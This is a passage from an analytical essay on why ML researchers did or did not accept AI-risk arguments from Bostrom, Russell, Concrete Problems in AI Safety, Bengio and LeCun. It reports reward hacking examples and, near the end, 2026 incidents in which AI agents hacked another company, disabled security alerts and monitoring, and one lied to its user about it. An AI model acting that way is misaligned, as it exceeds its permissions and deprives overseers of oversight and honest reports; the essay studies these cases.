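Kumkale and colleagues suggest that knowledge might not protect people from this kind of influence, because someone who wants a group to accept her may follow its members even when they contradict what she already knows and thinks. This could apply to doctoral students in AI, who depend on senior researchers for references and jobs, but Kumkale and colleagues did not test it. None of these experiments involved AI risk. The small reading test did give ML researchers texts about AI risk, but the texts differed as well as their authors.

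### What a textbook author can change

A textbook author can influence a field by changing what newcomers learn, even without persuading anyone who already works in it. Russell could do this by revising a textbook that lecturers already used, whereas Bostrom's book would reach their students this way only if they chose to assign it.

Russell and Norvig mentioned existential risk in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2009), mainly while surveying what other people had said. In the fourth edition (2020), they argue the point themselves, beginning in the first chapter. They write that the standard model is "probably not the right model in the long run". They observe that a self-driving car with a strict goal of safety would have to stay in the garage, and that a chess program able to reason beyond the board might blackmail its opponent or bribe the audience to rustle while the opponent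 was thinking. This would be neither stupid nor insane, since winning is the program's only objective.

Russell and Norvig also explain why the field could ignore the problem for so long. In a laboratory or a simulator, researchers can reset a system that has the wrong objective, correct it and try again. They say this stops being an option as more capable systems are used in the real world, and they propose the same remedy as *Human Compatible*. They also cite *Superintelligence* as one reason that worries about such machines have spread, so some students of AI now first learn of Bostrom from Russell's textbook.

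The revision affects the introduction much more than the rest of the book. Russell and Norvig admit that almost all of the technical material still follows the old model of machines with fixed objectives, because almost all research does. The exceptions include inverse reinforcement learning, the off-switch result, and the cooperative games from Russell's Berkeley work, which the textbook calls assistance games. Russell and Norvig give these ideas little room in the global edition, with about four pages on "Unknown Preferences" and three on learning from other people's behaviour, out of more than a thousand. A section on the ethics of AI near the end is longer, at about twenty pages.

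The fourth edition appeared after *Human Compatible*, so it cannot explain how researchers received that book. It may have led later students to see the alignment problem as an ordinary part of the subject. Testing this would require comparing students who learned from the two editions, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would make the results hard to interpret.

### Standing in AI and standing in deep learning

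The main objection to this explanation is that deep learning researchers did not see Russell as one of them. Krueger joined the field because of the deep learning boom that began in 2012, and he was excited when Russell spoke out. He thought it should have ended any claim that no serious people were worried. Instead, he recalls, the researchers around him dismissed Russell as "GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI"), meaning that he belonged to an era before machine learning took over, let alone deep learning. Journalists wanted to hear from Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, and Krueger remembers all three playing down the danger.

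This account is one person's memory of informal talk, and Krueger campaigns on AI risk. Hinton's gloomy remarks to Bostrom in 2015 don't fit it very well. But Krueger had wanted Russell to succeed, so he had little reason to invent the failure.

The GOFAI label was unfair to Russell. GOFAI usually refers to programs that manipulate symbols according to human-written rules, whereas much of his research is about probability and learning. The fourth edition of his textbook has a chapter on deep learning and lists Ian Goodfellow, a well-known deep learning researcher, among its contributing writers. But standing depends on what an audience believes, so none of that would have helped him with people who had already classified him as a GOFAI researcher.

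Krueger's story can also support the idea that messengers matter, since researchers who dismissed an argument because its author belonged to the wrong tradition were responding to the messenger. On this view, Russell had the wrong kind of standing with deep learning researchers, and one of their own would have done better. Hinton and Bengio gave prominent warnings in 2023, but ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier, which makes it hard to tell how much their standing mattered.

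Krueger noticed more respect for the subject in 2016, after the publication of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first workshop on AI safety at a leading ML conference. Several deep learning researchers co-wrote the paper, which fits the idea that researchers listen to people in their own field. But the paper also dealt with practical engineering problems, which could explain the respect equally well. Even then, Krueger found that people at conferences tended to answer politely and talk about their own work when he told them he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone.

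The explanation becomes impossible to refute if Russell counts as an insider when researchers listened to him and as an outsider when they did not. To avoid this, someone would have to ask a group of researchers whom they regard as one of their own before finding out whom they believe.

### Insiders on both sides

An author's rank is also a poor guide when people of similar rank disagree. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, rejected Russell's argument. Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, accepts much of it and draws the opposite conclusion. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", and gave four reasons:

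1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton said the results could be good or bad but encouraged people to think about them positively. He described the arrival of designed minds as one of the great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and said people could choose to see these minds as their offspring and be proud of them. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he argues against centralised control based on fear or safety and says people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He has also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful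 AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*.

Sutton describes a prospect that Russell and Norvig, in their textbook, call the gorilla problem. Gorillas have essentially no control over their future because a related species became more intelligent. Russell and Norvig think a similar loss of human control would be a design failure that engineers should prevent. Sutton thinks people are not entitled to decide how the future must go. He and Russell disagree mainly about what would be good and who should have a say in it, and expertise in AI does not settle those questions.

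Patel objected that people can reasonably fear some successors, even human ones, such as a future generation of Nazis. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over the world, and that he was open to change because he thought the present situation was "pretty bad". When Patel proposed giving AI good values, as parents try to do with children, Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. He did say that change should be voluntary, but that is hard to reconcile with his main claim, because people cannot refuse something that is going to happen anyway.

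Sutton said all this six years after *Human Compatible*, so it is not evidence of how he received the book. But it does mean that a researcher who relies on authority can find a textbook author to support either conclusion. In the made-up example, a denial from an equally credible expert would lower the researcher's estimate from 34 percent back to 5 percent. Bengio, who co-wrote a leading textbook on deep learning, eventually took Russell's side, but the researcher would then have to decide which textbook author to trust.

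But Russell could make a difference without persuading the other insiders. A researcher who had assumed that no leading figure in AI took the danger seriously would learn from him that at least one did, and a student can work without much embarrassment on a question that divides the experts. This is a good argument that his standing earned the subject some respect, but not that it brought agreement. He was not solely responsible for that respect, since Legg had written about superintelligent machines in his dissertation years before Russell's panel in Beijing.

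## The case that the technical framing made the difference

Russell may have done better with researchers because of how he framed the problem, regardless of what they thought of him. But "technical framing" covers at least three differences between his case and Bostrom's. Russell used the field's own language, such as objective functions and Markov decision processes, while Bostrom more often described scenarios. Russell also claimed less in some respects, since his argument needs neither a fast takeoff nor a machine that takes over the world. And he gave researchers problems they could publish papers on.

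A framing effect requires the argument to stay the same, so only the difference in language is clearly a matter of framing. Dropping the fast takeoff changes the argument, and adding research problems extends it. If researchers were responding to the weaker claim or to the research problems, Bostrom could not have won them over just by rewording his book.

### Familiar language and present-day examples

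*Human Compatible* was probably less technical than *Superintelligence*, if "technical" means formulas and specialist vocabulary. Russell kept most of his mathematics for papers, talks and online arguments. Scott Alexander, reviewing *Human Compatible* on Slate Star Codex, found it much more accessible than Bostrom's book and was struck that Russell had made the risk "not sound weird". Bostrom, by contrast, had asked what would happen if an AI froze everyone so that it didn't count as destroying them, or turned the whole Earth into computing material.

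Alexander explained that Russell starts with Facebook, algorithmic bias and self-driving cars, and traces their faults to machines that do what people tell them to do instead of what people want. Russell then argues that more capable machines will have the same fault. His usual example of an advanced machine is Robbie, a household robot that shops and books appointments for a woman named Harriet. "Singleton", Bostrom's word for a single power that controls the world, does not appear in the book's index. The book still includes the strange ideas, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction that "unhuman superminds" will fill cyberspace, but Russell doesn't dwell on them.

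Alexander is a psychiatrist, and he was imagining how general readers would react. Jacob Steinhardt, an ML researcher at Berkeley, gave a reason to expect a similar reaction from his colleagues. In a 2022 series of blog posts, he contrasted an engineering approach to ML risks with a philosophical one. Engineers start from failures in existing systems and ask which will get worse. Philosophers consider the limit of very advanced systems and take thought experiments seriously, including Bostrom's paperclip machine. Both groups expect trouble from badly chosen objectives, but engineers believe it because of cases like Facebook's recommendations, and philosophers because of arguments like those in *Superintelligence*. Steinhardt put the typical ML researcher's sympathy for the philosophical approach at about zero. If he is right, Russell's choice of examples mattered more than his vocabulary,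 because Russell and Bostrom shared a conclusion but Russell supported it with the kind of evidence engineers accept.

Steinhardt partly disagreed with the engineers. ML systems have repeatedly changed in kind as they grew, so he expected future systems to fail in ways that no present system does. For that reason, he thought researchers underrated thought experiments. A case built on present failures may therefore leave out the most serious dangers, even if it is easier to accept.

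Alexander thought the evidence was weak for some of Russell's present-day examples, such as fake videos and social media that radicalises people. He worried that people in 2040 might ask why they should believe AI scientists about superintelligence when the same scientists had once panicked about fake videos.

### Problems a researcher can publish on

The best comparison for Russell's framing is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They were deep learning insiders, but none had written the field's standard textbook, so the paper's reception can't have depended on that kind of fame.

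They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems. They divided these into five problems and illustrated each with a robot that cleans an office:

| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things people care about | Knock over a vase to finish sooner |
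| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that nobody intended | Disable its vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Asking people every time costs too much | Throw away a stray phone with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | The system does harm while it is learning | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Use methods from the office on a factory floor |

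The first two are versions of Russell's King Midas problem, but Amodei and colleagues turned them into questions that a researcher could start on the same week. An obvious way to prevent side effects is to penalise the robot according to *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the room's present state and its initial state. But the robot would then resist every change, including those that other people make. A better penalty compares the future the robot is bringing about with the one that would follow if it did nothing. However, "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box will drop it. The result also depends on how one measures distance, because a room with a spinning fan might count as constant or as always changing.

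A doctoral student can build a small simulation of any of these failures and test a fix. Amodei and colleagues also proposed experiments, including one in which researchers would train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and try to make it estimate its reliability accurately on noisy or accented speech, where existing systems were usually overconfident. These proposals gave researchers who shared Dietterich's standards something they could test, though they did not answer his question in Phoenix about how to test the idea of an intelligence explosion.

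Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, discussed the response that August in a conversation published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). Amodei said he had found the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but that they came from outside ML and he wanted to stay close to systems that people were already building. The reaction had been more positive than he expected. He thought sceptics had objected mainly to vagueness, and that the paper put the problem in a form where "you can actually sit down and write a paper on it". Both newcomers to ML and people established in the field had since told him they wanted to work on these topics.

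An author is not a neutral judge of his own paper's reception, but later work supports part of his account. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, calls *Concrete Problems* a "landmark paper" and describes follow-up research. This includes the AI Safety Gridworlds, a suite of simple simulated environments in which a program has to reach a location without doing anything irreversible on the way. It also includes inverse reward design, a method from Russell's Berkeley group in which a machine treats the reward it receives as an incomplete statement of what its designer wants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems* to explain the problems eight years later.

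*Concrete Problems* also helped Russell's ideas reach deep learning researchers. Amodei and colleagues listed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell's group had formulated as a game between a human and a robot, as one approach to avoiding side effects. They thought practical systems of that kind were still a long way off.

### One sceptic's two answers

Oren Etzioni's reactions in 2016 allow a rough comparison of how one person responded to the two framings. In February he complained that Bostrom's talk in Phoenix was devoid of data. According to Amodei, after *Concrete Problems* came out in June, a news article quoted Etzioni as saying, "These are the right people asking the right questions."

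Etzioni's praise for the questions supports the case for the technical framing, and he had wanted a technical treatment of safety twenty years before *Superintelligence*. In a 1994 paper that Amodei and colleagues cite, Daniel Weld and Etzioni urged the field to find ways of formalising Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must not harm humans.

But he praised the people as well as the questions, and those people included researchers from Google. Google's name may have helped with the press too. Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion of the risks as "very hypothetical and speculative" in Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. Amodei recalled headlines about Google getting practical, and The Robot Report, a trade publication, described the paper's concerns as more practical than any doomsday scenario.

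Etzioni still did not accept Bostrom's conclusion. In a 2016 GeekWire interview, he called the existential risk "way overblown" and said an asteroid was much more likely to annihilate life on Earth than AI was to turn evil. He evidently saw no conflict between this view and his praise for *Concrete Problems*, and there was none, because a reader could accept the paper without believing in an existential risk.

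### Hobbhahn's conversations

Marius Hobbhahn tried different ways of raising AI risk with academics while he was a student in Tübingen, Germany. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, posted in October 2022, describes 100 to 200 conversations over several years, mostly with doctoral students. They ranged from brief chats beside a poster at a meeting of about 150 European ML doctoral students to long discussions and talks.

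When he began with the risk of extinction, people were less likely to take him seriously. Some seemed to think he wanted attention, or was using a tiny chance of an enormous disaster to pressure them. They were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what happens inside a neural network or to keep a powerful system under control. He also found that doctoral students and postdocs tended to ignore a blog post but take a paper seriously, even without peer review.

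This is one person's impression. Hobbhahn knew which opening he was using, could suit it to the listener, and judged the response himself. His technical openings also usually left out extinction, so he changed the claim along with the language. Some were still alarming. In one, he suggested that a powerful system might have an incentive to deceive people once it understood that they were training it. In another, he asked listeners to consider how good GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already was, and what could go wrong with a similar system ten years later if nobody understood it. He reports that even this simple pitch usually convinced people that someone should work on the problem.

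The dislike of extinction talk may also be specific to his audience. A commenter who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members replied that conservative academics often responded well to arguments about extinction, while left-leaning ones cared more about bias and unemployment.

Hobbhahn reports that people who agreed with him rarely changed their work, even when they thought the problem was serious and knew how they could help. Doctoral students need publications, and they knew that AI safety was not yet an established academic field. Suggesting something close to what they already did helped most, such as inverse reinforcement learning for someone who worked on reinforcement learning. But many preferred to redescribe their existing topic so that it sounded more like safety, and Hobbhahn admits he once did this himself. So the number of papers that mention safety will overstate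 how much the framing changed research.

### Whether the milder claim explains it

A sceptic could say that people prefer a milder message simply because they have to agree to less. A combination of claims can never be more probable than any one of them. Suppose a researcher gives a 60 percent chance that badly chosen objectives will make very capable machines dangerous, a 20 percent chance that the takeoff will be fast and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that one project will gain a decisive advantage. If the danger from bad objectives is independent of the other two, her probability for the whole scenario is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 6 percent. With these numbers, she would accept Russell's main claim and reject Bostrom's main scenario even if the same person had written both books in the same style.

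The objection is strongest against *Concrete Problems*. Amodei told Conn's institute that he had not met anyone who thought nobody should work on the problem of AI systems doing things people didn't intend. A claim that everyone agrees with is probably not very demanding, and almost anyone can accept that a robot might break a vase.

Amodei partly answered the objection in the same conversation. He thought some of the scenarios Bostrom describes could result if an extremely powerful system had the problems in his paper. On this view, a researcher who accepts the vase example has accepted one premise of the larger argument. To accept the conclusion, she must also believe that such powerful systems are coming and that engineers will not have fixed the problem by then. Etzioni thought AI turning evil was improbable and hundreds of years away, so he could accept the vase example without accepting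 the larger argument.

Mildness can't fully explain how researchers responded to Russell, though. His request that the field stop building machines with fixed objectives is a large one, and LeCun and Mitchell rejected his argument even though it did not depend on a fast takeoff. It is also unclear how mild his message seemed to readers. Russell ends his chapter on the debate by quoting Alexander's joke that sceptics and believers both want a few bright people to start on the preliminary problems while everyone else stays calm. A reader who remembered that passage would think Russell wanted much less than he does.

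### Bostrom's jargon and LeCun's brakes

Bostrom also used technical language, which should have helped him if such language were enough. He gives a formula for the speed of a takeoff and writes about Bayesian agents, yet Lawrence complained that such terms were there to make weak arguments look rigorous, though he later dropped the complaint. Not every technical reader agreed with him, but his reaction shows that specialist terms can count against an author when a specialist thinks the author is using them loosely.

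LeCun is a harder case, because Russell used his terms correctly. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun did not dispute Russell's conclusion about the coffee MDP, but he denied that anyone would build such a machine without safeguards. He compared Russell's point to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which he wrote was true, though nobody would leave out the brakes.

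Any trained reader can check whether a mathematical model's conclusion follows from its assumptions, but no proof can settle whether those assumptions describe something real. Russell's MDP convinced LeCun that the conclusion followed, but did not convince him that the assumptions were realistic.

The technical language was more useful later in the debate. LeCun suggested that if a machine became clever enough to defeat people's attempts to give it a safe objective, a second machine of similar power could set the objective instead. He compared the second machine to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces outputs such as images and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Bengio, whose laboratory had invented these networks, replied that such judges tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the first network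 continues, the first network ends up producing only one kind of output. A machine that had to satisfy a fixed judge might similarly learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Bengio concluded that researchers still had much to learn about teaching machines moral objectives.

This did not persuade LeCun either, but it replaced an argument about how stupid future engineers would be with an objection to a specific safeguard. Researchers could test that objection on existing systems.

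### When technical language needs a trusted author

These cases suggest that technical language may help only when readers trust the author to use it properly. If so, researchers would see an equation from a trusted author as a summary of work they could check, but the same equation from someone they don't trust as decoration. This could be tested by giving researchers a plain or a technical version of the same argument, with each version appearing under both a trusted and an untrusted name. The technical version should be more persuasive than the plain one under the trusted name, but no more persuasive, or even less, under the untrusted name.

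The hypothesis would explain why neither standing nor framing seems sufficient alone. It also fits Alexander's suspicion that Russell might not have a special talent for sounding normal. Alexander wondered whether Russell was just retracing how he had come to the subject, through cautious mainstream research, whereas Alexander had come to it through transhumanists who enjoyed extreme scenarios. If Russell's framing did come from the career that gave him his standing, a philosopher could not easily have borrowed it.

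The evidence for it is thin. Lawrence could judge whether Bostrom was using "Bayesian rational agent" correctly, and he might have made the same complaint about a careless computer scientist. Trust should matter more when readers can't check a claim, such as whether future machines will resemble the model. LeCun doubted that they would, partly because the AI systems of 2019 did not use their objectives after training. Researchers who associated Russell with an older kind of AI had another reason to doubt his choice of model, whereas Amodei and his co-authors trained neural networks themselves.

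The hypothesis predicts that deep learning researchers would be more receptive to *Concrete Problems* than to Russell's coffee robot. They seem to have been, but *Concrete Problems* also made a claim that was easier to accept, because its robot only breaks a vase, while Russell's disables a human.

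## The case that neither mattered much until AI systems improved

*Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* drew many of the same objections, although Bostrom and Russell had different standing among researchers and argued in different terms. If researchers were objecting to the conclusion the books share, an author with better standing or better wording would not have helped much. Something else would have had to change their minds, most obviously progress in AI.

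### The same objections five years apart

Some objections to Bostrom and Russell are closely alike. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that a machine that pursued paperclips and ignored every other goal would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build one and give it power. The example is Bostrom's. Leslie saw no intelligence in Russell's ocean machine either, and in an excerpt on Book Marks, a site that collects book reviews, he accuses Russell of a "dizzyingly inconsistent account" of intelligence. Neither Pinker nor Leslie is an ML researcher, but ML researchers made the same points.

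| Objection | Put to Bostrom by | Put to Russell by | Made to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is ill-defined | Lawrence, Davis | Mitchell, Leslie | Both |
| A clever machine would not be so foolish | Lawrence, Davis, Pinker | Mitchell, Leslie | Both |
| Nobody would build it that way | Lawrence and Goertzel in part, Pinker | LeCun, Rossi | Both, more strongly to Russell |
| It is too far off | Feigenbaum, Etzioni | Mitchell, LeCun | Both |
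| It distracts from present harms | Lawrence, mildly | Zador, Dihal | Both, more strongly to Russell |
| A fast takeoff is unlikely | Davis, Dietterich | Mitchell, who attributed the idea to both | Mainly Bostrom |
| The author lacks experience or has a motive | Lawrence, an anonymous AAAI fellow | | Bostrom only |
| Other machines could protect people | | LeCun, Zador | Russell only |

Russell had expected such resistance and used part of his book to answer experts who dismissed the risk, but Mitchell and Leslie raised some of the same objections within weeks of its publication.

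Russell's claim was more cautious than Bostrom's, so the objection about takeoff should not have applied to him. But this made little difference to Mitchell at least, who wrote that Bostrom, Russell and others speculate that a machine with general human intelligence would quickly become superintelligent.

The table shows which objections people published, but not how many researchers held them or how firmly. If Russell had persuaded half of Bostrom's critics and the other half had kept publishing, the table would look much the same.

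### Which objections progress can answer

Better AI systems most directly weaken the objection that the danger is too far off, and do less to weaken the other objections. A researcher who expects a truly intelligent machine to have common sense can still say that each new system isn't truly intelligent yet, and one who trusts engineers to add safeguards can still expect them to do so.

The complaint about distraction may even grow stronger as AI spreads, because there are more present harms to be distracted from. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, was still making it in September 2026. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he argued that AI already does harm and that a constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse.

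If AI progress is what changes minds, it should mostly change the minds of people who, like Yoshua Bengio, thought the danger was real but remote.

### Bengio's account of his change of mind

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay posted on his website in August 2023, Bengio describes reading *Human Compatible* before it came out. The preprint made him more aware that people might lose control of superhuman machines. He understood the argument intellectually, he writes, but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally for me and my own career". He still believed that AI research was on balance good for science and society, with a few adjustments such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, and he continued his own project of adding deliberate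 reasoning to deep learning.

The same reader called the book "essential reading" in his endorsement. He may have meant it, but other researchers could not tell from this whether he would change his work.

Bengio gives four reasons for carrying on. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory performed so poorly that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He expected AI to bring society large benefits long before it became dangerous. And designing safety mechanisms for human-level AI seemed difficult because it would probably work quite differently from existing systems.

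OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. He decided that the best systems had largely mastered language and were, by some statistical standard, passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He had not expected this. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was visibly better at reasoning, though he thought its designers had probably changed little except the computing power, training time and data.

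That last observation undermined his belief that human-level AI would need very different methods. He had also spent more than two years on a new way of training large networks that might give them the reasoning they still lacked. More computing had already brought the field this far, and he could see a possible way to close the remaining gap, so he changed his estimate from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

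His concern grew through the winter and spring of 2023, and he signed an open letter asking for more caution with systems more powerful than GPT-4. Many of the worries he describes from this period are about misuse. Someone could cheaply retrain a harmless model for malicious purposes, or turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet, as the program AutoGPT had just shown. He also started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable.

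In the essay, Bengio does credit Hinton's May 2023 talk in Cambridge for the point that human-level machines would soon become superhuman, because computers can share what they have learned far faster than people can by speaking, at about 39 bits a second. But Bengio had signed the letter in March, so the talk cannot have started the change.

### What one case can show

People tend to oversimplify when they recall how they changed their minds, so Bengio's record from 2019 is a useful check on his memory. He had almost certainly read the preprint by the time of the Facebook debate, because his endorsement was ready for a book that went on sale twelve days later. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he took Russell's problem seriously but thought the machines were a long way off, which agrees with the essay.

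The essay describes him as looking the other way when it came to misuse and catastrophe, but he had raised both in the debate. In his last comment, he warned that as agents grow more powerful, a mismatch between their objectives and the common good could threaten all of society and leave little time to react. Either he later forgot how much he had said, or he could say it in public without letting it affect his work. The second explanation fits his distinction between understanding the argument and digesting it.

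Bengio was close to an ideal reader for Russell. He knew the mathematics, liked Russell's proposed remedy and had read the book closely enough to evaluate it. His case shows that a technical argument from a respected author can fail to redirect a sympathetic expert, and that better AI systems can then change that expert's mind. It doesn't show how common this was, or whether ChatGPT would have changed Bengio's mind if he hadn't read the book.

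He says he was slow because accepting the conclusion meant questioning the value of his life's work, and he thinks people naturally look for reassuring arguments instead. This explanation has little to do with who wrote the book or how, since the conclusion is as hard to accept from a computer scientist as from a philosopher. It may have been easier to accept in 2019 because the danger seemed distant. An estimate of 5 to 20 years put the danger within the childhood or youth of his grandson, who is mentioned in the essay and was then 20 months old.

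### Whether the book worked with a delay

A defender of Russell could reply that the book had prepared Bengio to react. On this view, an argument about future machines has little effect until they seem near, and then it has a large one, so 2019 was too early to measure its influence.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a researcher's concern equals the chance that human-level machines arrive within 20 years, multiplied by the chance that people would then lose control of them. Reading the book raises only the second figure, from 10 to 50 percent, while better systems raise only the first, from 5 to 60 percent.

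| | Has not read the book | Has read it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, 5% chance of arrival | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 2023, 60% chance of arrival | 6% | 30% |

In 2019 the book adds 2 percentage points to her concern, which a survey would probably miss. In 2023 it adds 24 points, although she has not opened it since. She might sincerely say that ChatGPT changed her mind, because her concern jumped from 2.5 to 30 percent when the systems improved. But without the book it would have risen only to 6 percent. When two causes multiply, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

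Bengio's essay repeats an estimate from Russell's *Human Compatible* of what human-level AI would be worth. Near the end, Bengio urges the field to discuss the question "what if we succeed?", the title of Russell's panel in Beijing ten years earlier. These echoes show that he remembered Russell's work. But he also says he read more about safety in 2023, so he might have found the same arguments then anyway. A book can also matter after a breakthrough simply because worried people can turn to it then, even if nobody had read it earlier.

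One could distinguish a delayed effect from no effect by comparing researchers who had read *Human Compatible* with researchers who had not, but who held similar opinions before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the book had prepared its readers, their concern should have risen more or sooner than the others' after the release. If it had no effect, concern should have changed similarly in both groups. The records of who had read the book would have to date from before the release, because people who have become worried are more likely to remember a book that warned them.

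Even then, researchers who chose to read the book in 2019 may already have been more open-minded. A lecturer could avoid this problem by assigning the book to a random half of a class and following both halves through the next large advance in AI. If the halves differed only after the advance, that would be good evidence that the book had a delayed effect.

### LeCun in 2026

Yann LeCun's position is hard to reconcile with either the delayed-effect view or the simpler view that progress changes minds. He heard the argument directly from Russell and saw the same systems as Bengio. Yet according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he is the only one of deep learning's three Turing Award winners who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI.

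Part of the explanation is that LeCun interprets the progress differently. Bengio took fluent language as a sign that human-level AI was close. In April 2026, LeCun told an audience at Brown University that "AI sucks" and that language models fool people into thinking they are smart, according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In *Learning Abstractions*, an interview in the journal *Daedalus* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain, but that this will take several conceptual breakthroughs.

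He mainly wants a world model, which predicts the state that would follow from the present state of the world and an imagined action. Given a goal, a machine could then search for a sequence of actions that leads to it. He says a pure language model does no such search, and that generating many answers and picking the best is a very primitive version of it.

In 2019 LeCun told Russell that nobody yet had a good design for the kind of machine LeCun now hopes to build. He now runs a company, AMI Labs, and says he devotes all his efforts to this work. Russell's coffee robot is a planner with an objective and a perfect model of its tiny world, so the argument applies more directly to the machines LeCun hopes to build than to the chatbots he dismisses.

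LeCun answers that people will remain in charge. Even if the machines are better researchers, "we will still be their boss", much as a professor directs a doctoral student. He acknowledges that the student, unlike the machines, is supposed to become independent. He says people will keep the role because they use the tools for their own benefit, which explains why they would want to stay in charge but not how they would manage it.

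LeCun gave a more technical answer in February 2026, when he disagreed with Bengio about whether AI systems should have goals. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post, reproduces what he wrote. By his account, Bengio had told a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, like an idealised scientist, because goals could give them dangerous drives. LeCun wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", but argued that this is because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He would build machines that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails that they cannot break.

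LeCun's proposal is close to what Russell calls the standard model, with constraints added. A constraint is stronger than the penalty in the coffee example because it rules out an option no matter how valuable it is. But LeCun still has to explain how anyone would list all the guardrails.

Bengio has moved further from the standard model than Russell, who would keep an objective but leave the machine uncertain about it. In 2019 Bengio hoped that machines could learn good objectives and that this would work better than hard rules. By 2026 he and LeCun were arguing about which design would be safe, a subject LeCun had compared in 2019 to the sex of angels. LeCun's estimate of the danger has hardly changed, but he now treats the safety of objectives as an engineering problem.

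The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun, speaking in Seoul on 12 October 2026, called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that outside mathematics and software development, AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, and that it advances gradually in many fields, so no superpowered machine will suddenly appear and rule humanity. Mathematics and software are large exceptions, because AI researchers use them to build better AI. Gradual progress is an objection to Bostrom's fast takeoff, but Russell's argument does not depend on one.

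LeCun also objects to the people giving the warning. He told Forlini that people in AI safety usually have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI. He called Dario Amodei "deluded". Amodei is himself a deep learning researcher, yet he received the same kind of personal attack that Bostrom had in 2016.

### Safeguards that did not hold

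By the time LeCun spoke to Forlini, OpenAI's agents had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on their own initiative. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, which he called totally preventable. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed leaky, "horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

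He meant this as reassurance, but a machine that does what people ask and produces results they did not want is also Russell's description of the problem. If the leading companies are as careless as he now says, his 2019 argument that only incompetent people would leave out safeguards is no longer very reassuring.

Two more incidents came to light within days. In one, an OpenAI agent switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team, and in the other, an agent removed a monitoring tool and then falsely told its user that it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, but that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence.

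These agents were more autonomous than the systems LeCun had described in 2019, and OpenAI had installed monitoring, the kind of safeguard he said nobody would leave out. Both agents reasoned about whether to keep the monitoring, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it.

The incidents don't go as far as Russell's coffee robot example, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that either agent was trying to avoid being switched off. The company also found the problems and began work on a fix, as LeCun had said people would. But a fix depends on someone noticing the fault, and one of the agents had given its user false information about it.

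## What surveys and a reading test can separate

Few researchers argued about either book in public, and most of those who did already had firm opinions. Surveys also reach people who never wrote about Bostrom or Russell. They can show how common an opinion is and roughly when it changed, but only an experiment can show whether an author's name or wording changed it.

### Russell's argument in three surveys

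AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML to judge an argument presented under Stuart Russell's name. The question began "Stuart Russell summarizes an argument" and quoted his 2014 reply on Edge, "Of Myths and Moonshine". The quoted passage combines the King Midas problem with instrumental convergence.

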